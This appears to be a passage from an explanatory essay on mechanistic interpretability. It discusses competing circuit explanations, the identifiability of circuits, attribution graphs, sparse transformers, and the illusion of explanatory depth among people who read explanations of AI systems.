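If the correct answer moves *c* to *d*, then doing *y* to *c* leads to the same place as undoing *x* from *d*. The heights are equal and the total is zero, so no neuron counts against the correct answer. Any other answer also has one total for each of the five corners, and any of these could count against it. The five totals add up to zero because each height appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the heights are all different, a wrong answer's totals can't all be zero, so at least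 one is positive. As an invented example, suppose the corners have heights 1 to 5, and *x* and *y* both leave the books alone. An answer that swaps the corners at heights 1 and 4 has totals of 3, −3, 0, 0 and 0, so its penalty is 3, while the correct answer, leaving the books alone, has no penalty and wins.

This explains what both earlier groups saw. The height of *d* after undoing *x* depends only on where *d* lands, so it takes five values, one for each class of 24 rearrangements, as Stander and colleagues found. It is also a weighted sum of the entries in the matrix for *x*, as Chughtai and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues proved that any stored numbers with both patterns must have this corner-and-height form.

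The earlier groups were therefore right about the individual neurons but lacked an account of how the neurons worked together. The matrix explanation left open how neurons that only add numbers and cut off negative totals could multiply matrices. The coset explanation required a neuron's two numbers to cancel in the right cases, but many sets of numbers do that, including some that would make the network perform badly. It also left out the bias, which Wu and colleagues found was large. In their account, the bias removes an unwanted term from the part of the network that deals with odd and even rearrangements.

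Their explanation also accounted for a pattern Chughtai and colleagues had noticed, that the networks learned the standard representation much more often than another of the same dimension. The smallest suitable shape for the standard representation has 5 corners, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of corners. The other representation needs 10 corners and 100 neurons, which is most of the network.

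To test the explanation as a whole, Wu and colleagues used it to prove a minimum accuracy for each of 100 newly trained networks. For 45 of them, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the 2.20 seconds needed to try all 14,400 questions. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. The coset explanation guaranteed only that each network's accuracy was at least 0 per cent, which is true of any network.

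A guarantee of zero does not refute the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation describes something real about the networks, and that their way of turning it into a proof may have been too pessimistic. Their own explanation also fails for many of the networks. In many of those with poor guarantees, they found that the neurons did not all share one "up" direction, or that some pairs of corners had no neuron.

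All 100 networks nevertheless had the neuron-level patterns that both earlier groups had reported. A reviewer who checked every neuron for those patterns would have passed all 100, whether or not they fit the new explanation.

### Why the experiments did not settle the dispute

Stander and colleagues warned that more than one theory can fit the same observations, and said they became confident only after altering the networks and seeing the results they expected. They swapped the stored numbers for *x* and *y*, reversed their signs, added random noise, and replaced the cut-off at zero with the absolute value, so that a total of −3 became 3 instead of 0. With the absolute value, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and the loss fell. They thought this was a strange result that the matrix explanation did not predict.

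Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on networks that add numbers on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is a prime number, the hours of this clock have no useful cosets, so the coset explanation cannot be true of these networks. The average accuracies, over 128 networks for each task, were:

| Change to the network | Five-object rearrangements (Stander and colleagues) | 53-hour clock (Wu and colleagues) |
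|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the numbers for *x* and *y* | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs for *x* only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Use the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had the same kind of effect on both sets of networks. For the absolute value, the reason is a piece of algebra. If *s* is a neuron's total, then

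max(0, *s*) = (*s* + |*s*|) / 2

and in the circuit Wu and colleagues describe, the contributions from *s*/2 cancel across the neurons. Only |*s*|/2 matters, so using |*s*| roughly doubles the signal and makes an already accurate network more confident. Reversing both signs does little harm for the same reason, since |−*s*| = |*s*|.

The coset explanation passed experiments that could have refuted it, but this gave it little support, because networks that work differently would have passed them too. An intervention helps a reviewer choose between two explanations only if the explanations predict different results. The California swap is evidence against the explanation that the model simply memorised that "Austin" follows the Dallas sentence, because memorisation gives no reason to expect the swap to produce "Sacramento". The swap is much less useful for distinguishing the published explanation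 from others in which the model also uses the state as an intermediate step.

### How many explanations fit one network

Researchers eventually found a better explanation of the group networks, so rival explanations may be only a temporary problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests could single out one explanation even in principle. They applied the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely.

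Researchers trained a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit on its own, and they found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a simple logical operation. They found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

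Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on, and 2 when both are on. If a researcher treats anything above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes "or", but with a threshold of 1.5 it computes "and". Both descriptions are accurate, but they lead to different accounts of the algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry out its intermediate steps. They tested those neurons with swaps like the California one, checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to match their steps to neurons.

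As Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' two middle layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The numbers fell as networks had to learn more operations at once, but only up to about four operations. They also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

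These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, since two circuits that differ by one idle connection count separately. But this way of counting doesn't explain how two different algorithms could both pass a strict test on the same network. Selecting for simplicity still left several candidates.

Results from language models are mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different structures but the same function in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But the alternative circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not functionally interchangeable, so a reviewer's choice between them could matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.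 Clean examples such as the Dallas prompt, which the model completed very confidently, may therefore make unique explanations seem more common than they are.

Different networks can also do the same task in different ways. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 networks trained to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were perfectly accurate, but the smallest set of units that carried the running answer, by the paper's standard, had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in the remaining one. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a verified explanation of one network applies to another with the same behaviour.

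Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that explanations may not need to be unique. If people want an explanation in order to predict or control a network, several might serve equally well. Physicists can describe a planet's motion using the forces on it at each moment or a single quantity calculated for its whole path, and both methods give the same predictions. Williams and colleagues' argument that a network may have no single correct division into parts also lends some support to this reply.

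This reply seems right when the rival explanations agree about whatever the reviewer needs to know. Someone who treats a neuron as "or" and someone who treats it as "and" can both predict the output of the "exclusive or" network. But the coset explanation and the one from Wu and colleagues were not equally useful, because only one supported a guarantee of accuracy. Rival algorithms are a serious problem if a reviewer needs to know which algorithm the network uses, for example to predict its behavior in untested conditions.

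Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards for reviewers who do need a unique explanation. These could require researchers to account for all of a network's internal states and give causal evidence for leaving any component out. Researchers could also test an explanation against several criteria at once. Méloux and colleagues are not sure that any standard could always produce a unique explanation.

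### From the role of each part to the organisation

Hu and colleagues distinguish three things researchers can learn about a part: that it matters, what it does, and how its job depends on the jobs of other parts. Researchers can know that a part matters without knowing what it does, and can know what each part does without knowing how the parts work together. Hu and colleagues illustrate the second point with an experiment on mice.

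The mice had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, the activity of neurons in a planning area on both sides of the brain predicted which movement the mouse would make. Each side might have sustained its own activity, the two sides might have acted as backups for each other, or each might have depended on the other. Measuring how well the neurons on each side predicted the movement could not distinguish between these three possibilities.

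The researchers briefly silenced one side. When its activity resumed, it had shifted, but it quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay. The comparison suggests that either side can hold the plan, and that a connection between them lets an undisturbed side restore the other. Neither experiment alone would have shown this, because the recovery after silencing one side could have come from elsewhere in the brain, and the failure after silencing both could have meant that silencing always causes lasting disruption.

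Hu and colleagues recommend the same approach for artificial networks. Once researchers have proposed a role for each part, they can list the ways the roles might depend on one another. They can then alter particular inputs, outputs or paths and measure the intermediate steps that should change under each possibility. In the Dallas circuit, they could block the path through Texas, then the shortcut, then both, and measure the activity of "say Austin" each time. If either route alone kept "say Austin" almost fully active, the routes would be backups for each other. If each route alone produced about half the activity, their contributions would add up. The published diagram, which has an arrow for each route, fits either case.

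As with tests of completeness, the number of experiments grows quickly with the number of parts. Even the Dallas diagram, with six groups of features, has 15 pairs to suppress.

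## Whether a person can take in a whole circuit

The Dallas diagram has six boxes, few enough for most people to keep in mind. But researchers cut it down from a much larger attribution graph. A reviewer who wants to know whether it leaves out anything important has to go back to that graph or trust the researchers.

### How large the graphs are

Ameisen and colleagues found roughly a hundred active features for each token of a prompt. The arrows between them can number in the millions, even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine out of ten nodes and all but about one in 500 arrows. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, which they say is too much to interpret all at once. Looking at 20,000 arrows for one second each would take about five and a half hours.

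A program decides which nodes to keep by estimating how much each one influences the output. It ignores the arrows' signs and scales the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its arrows, and one node's influence on another is the sum of the strengths of all the paths between them. For example, with invented numbers, if "Dallas" supplies 0.4 of the input to "Texas" and "Texas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "Austin", that path has a strength of 0.2. A direct arrow of 0.1 from "Dallas" to "Austin" would bring the influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" to 0.3. The program keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80 per cent of the total influence, then prunes the arrows by a similar rule. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to make the graph small enough to read without losing the important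 paths.

They measure the cost of pruning with a completeness score, which is not the completeness that Wang and colleagues test. It is roughly the share of the input to the important nodes that the graph accounts for, with error nodes and pruned nodes counting as unexplained. For one prompt about an acronym, the scores were:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
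| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph with 27 nodes would fit on a page, but it leaves about two fifths of this input unexplained.

Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, although follow-up experiments can take longer. Anthropic has also estimated that it takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. These times apply only to the quarter or so of prompts on which the method gave satisfying insight. In one failure, a request for malicious software was written in scrambled capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

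### The argument from size

Some researchers think that a large network has no explanation a person could grasp. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that a program of under 100 lines can learn to recognise objects in pictures. The trained network has millions of weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Anyone can inspect every weight, but Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they grasp how the network tells a cat from a dog.

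Lillicrap and Kording's main idea is compressibility. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go as well as the best players. Many books teach the game, but any small set of rules leaves out others that matter a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording expect a network that does many different things well to be even harder to compress than one that plays Go.

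They think this is because the world is full of arbitrary facts. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. Nobody could work this out from general principles, so a network that knows it must have stored it. Their argument is roughly:

1. To understand how a network works, a person needs a description of it that is compact enough to grasp.
2. A network that does complex tasks as well as people do contains a great deal of information about the world.
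3. Most of that information cannot be compressed.
4. Therefore no compact description can capture how the network works.
5. Therefore people cannot understand how it works by studying a description of the trained network.

Lillicrap and Kording suggest understanding how networks learn instead. A network's general design, the rule for adjusting its weights and the training objective can all be described in a few pages. People who understand these can change them and train new networks for other tasks. Lillicrap and Kording recommend the same approach to neuroscientists. They allow, though, that someone may find an intermediate language that describes trained networks compactly.

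Understanding how a model was trained would not answer most of a reviewer's questions about a circuit. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Haiku and still had to run experiments to find out whether it identifies the state before the capital. The training rules give a reason to expect the model to learn to say "Austin", since this reduces its error, but a two-step procedure and a memorised sentence would both reduce it.

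### Whether an explanation can be short

Lillicrap and Kording are probably right that no short description contains everything a large network has learned. A circuit explanation covers much less, only one behaviour and sometimes only one prompt.

An explanation can also separate a procedure from the facts it uses. The procedure "find the state, then find its capital" is short, but it relies on a list of 50 capitals that no rule generates. A person can understand how someone looks up a capital in an atlas without memorising the atlas. Lillicrap and Kording similarly separate compact principles from incompressible data, but they look for the principles in the training process. The Dallas circuit suggests that researchers can sometimes find such principles in the trained network too.

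Size alone doesn't determine whether a network has a short explanation. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose activity always stays within six dimensions, so six numbers are enough to specify its state at any moment. This was an unusually simple network, in which effects just add up, and describing its activity doesn't necessarily explain what the activity is for. Some networks also become simpler as they learn. In grokking, a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then suddenly starts getting new ones right. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the network's internal complexity typically falls at that point, which suggests that a more compact procedure has replaced the stored examples.

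Addition shows how far a description of a language model's features can be compressed. Ameisen and colleagues found 2,931 features that were prominent when their 18-layer model added numbers up to 99, and most belong to one of a few types. Some respond to a number in the question, others to a combination such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and others to a property of the sum. In Haiku, one path works out the last digit while other paths estimate the size of the answer, and together they produce the result.

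This summary is short and useful, but it doesn't always predict what the model will do. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6" in 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, which makes sense if the path for the last digit was now adding 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise readers to be skeptical of this kind of reasoning.

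Lindsey and colleagues are more pessimistic about faithful descriptions than about useful ones. They say that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". If so, a reviewer can hope for a short explanation that answers some questions, but should expect it to fail on others.

### Grouping and memory

The argument from size also assumes that a person has to grasp the whole description at once, but people understand many things that they can't hold in mind in full detail. A programmer can work on a program with a million lines, and a doctor can understand a body with trillions of cells. They do it by grouping details into units, grouping those into larger units, and looking inside a unit only when they need to.

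In 1956 George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in mind for a short time, and later estimates were closer to four. But a single item can contain a lot, because people can group several items into one. Psychologists call this chunking. For example, someone who knows that 101 and 110 are the binary forms of 5 and 6 can remember the digits 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 as 5 and 6.

Chunking depends on what a person has already learned. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon briefly showed people chess positions and asked them to rebuild them from memory. A master placed far more pieces correctly than a beginner when the positions came from real games, but this advantage almost disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. The master did better on real positions by recognising familiar arrangements of several pieces.

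This may be why Lindsey and colleagues say that mechanisms stand out "to a trained eye". They found that certain structures recur in their graphs. Paths often start with features for particular words, pass through more abstract features and end with features that promote a particular output. Shortcuts often run alongside these longer paths. Someone who has read many graphs can probably recognise each of these structures as one unit, while a regulator reading their first graph sees many separate boxes and arrows.

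Grouping works especially well in computer programs because programmers design the units to be separate. Someone can use a function that sorts a list without reading its code, since the rest of the program normally depends only on the sorted list. Nobody designs an organism this way, so its units have less clear boundaries. Thinking of the heart as a pump is useful, but the heart also releases a hormone that acts on the kidneys, which biologists had to discover by experiment.

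A trained network is more like an organism than a program. Ordinary training doesn't require a group of features to have one job or to affect the rest of the network in only one way. So the success of grouping in programs is weak evidence that it will work for circuits. Its success in biology is better evidence, but biologists had to learn where each grouping fails.

### What a supernode leaves out

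A supernode is a chunk of features that researchers group by hand. Its label names only the shared property that matters on the prompt.

| Supernode | Why the researchers grouped the features | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Digital", in a prompt whose answer is the acronym "DAG" | They all help to produce the letter D | The features respond to the word in different cases and contexts |
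| "Texas", in the Dallas prompt | They all respond to text about the state | One responds to law and government in Texas |
| "Michael Jordan", in a prompt about the sport he plays | They help to produce "basketball" | Some respond to other celebrities, and one responds more strongly to "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan" |

A reader can't recover the features from the label "Texas" the way a person can turn 5 back into 101 in the binary example. To see them, the reader has to open the full graph, which Anthropic published in interactive form.

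The arrows between supernodes also lose information, because each one averages over the features in the receiving box. Suppose, for simplicity, that a box has three equally weighted features, which get 60, 30 and 0 per cent of their input from "Dallas". The arrow would show 30 per cent, the same as if each feature had received 30 per cent. If the third feature mattered most for some other question, a reader of the diagram would wrongly expect "Dallas" to affect it.

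A supernode also may not correspond to any fixed unit in the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" but found no "say during" feature that was active on all of them. A "say during" supernode would therefore contain different features on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism found on one prompt also operates on another.

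Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of their interventions, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. This is a sensible precaution, but a reviewer still can't tell from it whether another reasonable grouping would have led to a different explanation. Lindsey and colleagues call their diagrams "subjectively determined simplifications". A reviewer who uses one for a question it wasn't made to answer needs to check whether the grouping hides something relevant.

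### Reading about a replacement

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, corrected to match the original model's output on one prompt. A person who took in every node and arrow would have taken in only this replacement. Some of the graph's simplicity comes from the replacement and may not exist in the original network.

Ameisen and colleagues compared two replacement models on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". In their usual replacement model, features can affect many later layers directly. In the other, each feature affects only a single layer. The single-layer version showed a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The usual version collapsed this path into features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read but hid a process in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened one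 another. If the original network has that process, the easier graph is wrong about how the answer develops.

The researchers tested how closely the two models match inside by making the same changes to the internal activations of both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is identical, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. In another test, on 20 prompts, they compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original network, and found a correlation of 0.72. The graphs are therefore a reasonable guide to the original network, especially over short distances, but some paths may be wrong.

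Some of the experiments on the original network are also weaker evidence than they appear. When Lindsey and colleagues suppress a supernode, they hold the outputs of the neuron layers at altered values up to a chosen layer. Before that layer, the effects on other features are guaranteed to agree with the direct effects in the graph, so finding them confirms very little. The indirect effects after that layer are informative, and the change in the model's answer is the most informative. The model's answer changing to "Sacramento" therefore supports the Dallas explanation more than a fall in the activity of the next box does.

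### Sharing the work among several people

If several people can divide up a circuit, none of them has to take in all of it. Large interpretability projects already divide their work. Ameisen and 26 colleagues split up the development of the method, the computing infrastructure, the interactive interface and the case studies.

A team could show that it understands a circuit by answering new questions together, even if no member could answer them alone. Suppose one person has studied how city features activate state features, and another has studied the "say a capital" features. Together they could predict that suppressing both the "Dallas" and "say a capital" features will lead to an answer that is neither "Austin" nor another capital.

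Splitting the circuit between two people works because its two parts are nearly independent. In the earlier experiment, suppressing "Dallas" barely changed "say a capital". If one part made up for the loss of the other, each person could be right about their own part and the team could still get the wrong answer. At least one person has to understand how the parts fit together, but can leave most of the details to others.

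Sharing the work therefore helps more with the number of features than with the claim about how they are organised. It also does little for a reviewer outside the team, who has only the team's report.

### Networks trained to have smaller circuits

Researchers can train networks that are easier to read, instead of finding better ways to read ordinary ones. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections for researchers to trace.

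The models were trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it well with every other part of the model held at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The researchers chose three tasks to study in detail because their circuits looked simple.

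The published diagram shows all 12 nodes and 9 connections in the circuit for closing a quotation. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. It has 7 nodes and 4 connections. One part detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages its activity over all the text so far. A second head chooses two brackets if the average is high enough. The average is roughly

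depth signal ≈ number of opening brackets ÷ number of tokens so far

For example, two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, while two in 40 tokens give 0.05, the same as one in 20. Anyone who understands the circuit can predict that the model will make mistakes on long nested lists, because the signal becomes too weak. Gao and colleagues tested this on the whole network, which did wrongly close long nested lists with one bracket. They also predicted that an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a simple list with two brackets, and it did. The problem with long lists also appeared in ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence of understanding, because the researchers used the explanation to predict behavior that they could not have predicted from the circuit's score.

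Even these circuits each took about a day of a researcher's work, including removing unnecessary parts and running experiments to check the descriptions. The bracket diagram is also incomplete. Its parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and neurons and attention channels missing from the diagram account for another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace this circuit without already knowing which task to look for.

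The main disadvantage of these models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, both in training and in use. Making a model sparser while keeping its total size fixed makes it easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They do not expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

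They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They changed the part of the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, then translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. The method could help people study existing networks, but they would again be studying a stand-in for the network.

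Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, later tested how much of a sparse network people can describe beyond a few chosen circuits. They used a language model to write short candidate descriptions of when each weight matters. To test a description, they switched the weight off everywhere except where, according to the description, it mattered. The description passed if this restored most of the network's performance and switching the weight on only in the other places did not. They then repeated the test on new text.

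About 15 per cent of the non-zero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model had a short description that reliably passed, compared with 9.6 per cent for another sparse model and 1.5 per cent for an ordinary model with the same design. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the sampled weights still had no such description, and a description of when a weight matters does not explain what it does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

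## Telling understanding from the feeling of it

Most people can read the Dallas diagram in a minute or two and come away feeling they know how the model found "Austin". The enthusiast felt this too, but gave a wrong answer about the "say a capital" features. Psychologists have measured how badly this feeling can mislead people about everyday objects, and other researchers have found similar mistakes among readers of explanations of AI systems.

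### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people overestimate how well they can explain the way things work. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Their experiment, according to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, went as follows:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
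2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

In several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, or the plots of films. So people can judge fairly well whether they know a country's capital, but they are worse at judging whether they know how something works, which is what a circuit explanation describes.

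*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises several causes that Rozenblit and Keil suggested. One is that people who can name the main parts of a system tend to assume they know how the whole system works. This is a particular risk with circuit diagrams because every box has a label. Another is that people find it hard to tell when an explanation is complete, whereas they know when they have named a country's capital.

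The effect seems to be reliable. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. But researchers disagree about what causes it. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suggested that people may misread the first question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that someone asked "How does this work?" might think of how to use the device and rate themselves highly on that.

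The three experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* raise a different problem. People who tried to explain how a zipper works then reported knowing less about how snow forms. Finding gaps in their knowledge of zippers can't have shown them anything about snow, so trying to explain something may just make people more modest in general.

Even if one of these objections correctly explains why the ratings fall, the first ratings are still a poor measure of whether someone understands a mechanism. Expertise doesn't seem to remove the problem, since researchers have found the illusion in experts as well as novices. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that it may affect scientists at work, and Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, notes recent views that scientists may not differ much from laypeople in this respect.

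### The same illusion with explanations of AI

Chromik and colleagues tested whether people overestimate their understanding of an AI system after reading explanations of its decisions. Participants played lenders on an imaginary loan website. A model that takes a vote among 100 decision trees predicted how likely each borrower was to miss a payment. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time in a table. Facts about the borrower were shaded red if they raised the predicted risk and blue if they lowered it. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the prediction by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32 per cent.

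Forty people took part with a researcher present and another 107 took part online. Their average ratings of their own understanding, out of 7, were:

| When they gave the rating | Researcher present | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
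| After answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Six of the test questions asked participants to place a borrower's predicted risk in one of five ranges. The other two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. Participants averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight with a researcher present and 2.66 online, while guessing would average 1.86. The explanations made the online participants feel that they understood the model better, but both groups got only about one more question right than they would have by guessing.

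The online group rated themselves as highly after answering the questions as before, and lowered their ratings only when they saw their scores. This suggests that reviewers who test their own understanding need to compare their answers with the model's, because they may not notice that they are guessing.

Nobody took the test without seeing the explanations, so the study cannot show how much the explanations helped. The test was also demanding because it asked laypeople about the model's general behaviour after they had seen explanations of individual predictions.

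### Convincing labels in BERT

Researchers can also be misled when they label the parts of a network. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model from Google. They labelled its neurons in a common way, by finding the sentences that activate each neuron most and looking for what those sentences have in common.

The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash among others. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it described events on particular dates, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. The top sentences from novels described people taking something out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Someone who had seen only one of these collections would think its pattern was a good label for the neuron.

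This was not peculiar to neuron 221. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set came from the top sentences or from a random draw. In four collections of text, both annotators found a pattern in:

- 80 per cent of the sets that activated a single neuron most.
- 82 per cent of the sets that most activated a random direction, which is an arbitrary mixture of neurons.
- 14 per cent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

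A random mixture of neurons looked just as meaningful as a real neuron. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found several reasons for the illusion. BERT gives similar sentences similar internal states, so the ten sentences that activate a neuron most are often similar to one another whatever the neuron does. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, so a different collection produces a different pattern. Annotators also varied in how many patterns they reported. One reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another reported 40 in 25 sets.

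The patterns were real properties of the sentences, so a reviewer who checked the label against the same collection would have confirmed it. Some directions seemed to keep the same meaning across all four collections, since the frequency of certain words rose or fell steadily along them. But the annotators could not have identified these directions from the top sentences alone.

Anthropic's labels rely partly on the same kind of evidence. Its features may be less vulnerable than BERT's neurons because few are active at once, so each tends to be more specific. A reviewer can still ask whether a label holds for a different collection of text. The California swap also shows how the features affect the model's answer, which a list of top sentences cannot show.

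### Predicting the model's answers

If feelings and plausible labels are unreliable, a reviewer needs tests that a person without understanding would probably fail. The most common test is to have people predict what the model will do on new inputs, and their success is called simulatability.

A good score shows that people can anticipate the model, but they may not need the explanation to do it. Someone who has never seen the Dallas diagram would guess that the model says "Tallahassee" when asked for the capital of the state containing Miami, because that is the right answer. A useful test therefore has to compare people who have the explanation with people who don't, and include questions the model gets wrong.

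Early tests of this kind were discouraging. In 2018 Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied a system that answers questions about pictures, and found that the explanations they tested did not help people predict its answers. In 2020 Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on models that classify text and tables of data, and found clear evidence of a benefit in only a few cases. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. Similarly, Chen and colleagues later found that when language models explain their own answers, plausible explanations are no more likely to lead people to correct predictions.

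Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a test of this kind with 28 student volunteers. Most used language models often, but only two had in-depth knowledge of explainable AI. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, along with GPT-4's answer. They then predicted its answer to a related question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its reasoning. The instructions told them to predict the model's answer even if they thought it was wrong.

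When the volunteers had the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 and their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. The gain in accuracy is about 15 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance, and Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample is too small to detect small effects reliably. They conclude that explanations "consistently improve" people's predictions, but their figures support only the weaker claim that the volunteers became much more confident and at most slightly more accurate.

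The result depended on how the researchers had changed the question:

| Change to the question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Swapped a word for a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reversed an assumption in the question | 36% | 40% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Rewritten by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
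| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

When the new question was nearly the same as the old one, people did well by assuming that the model would give the same answer, so the explanation added little. When the new question reversed an assumption, they did worse than a coin toss even with the explanation.

The volunteers also wrote down their reasons. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that the model also applied to the new question, but they could mislead. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

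### When a language model stands in for the reader

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to read the explanation and make the predictions instead. Hong and Roth did this too, and the explanations seemed to help the models much more than they had helped people. Average accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one.

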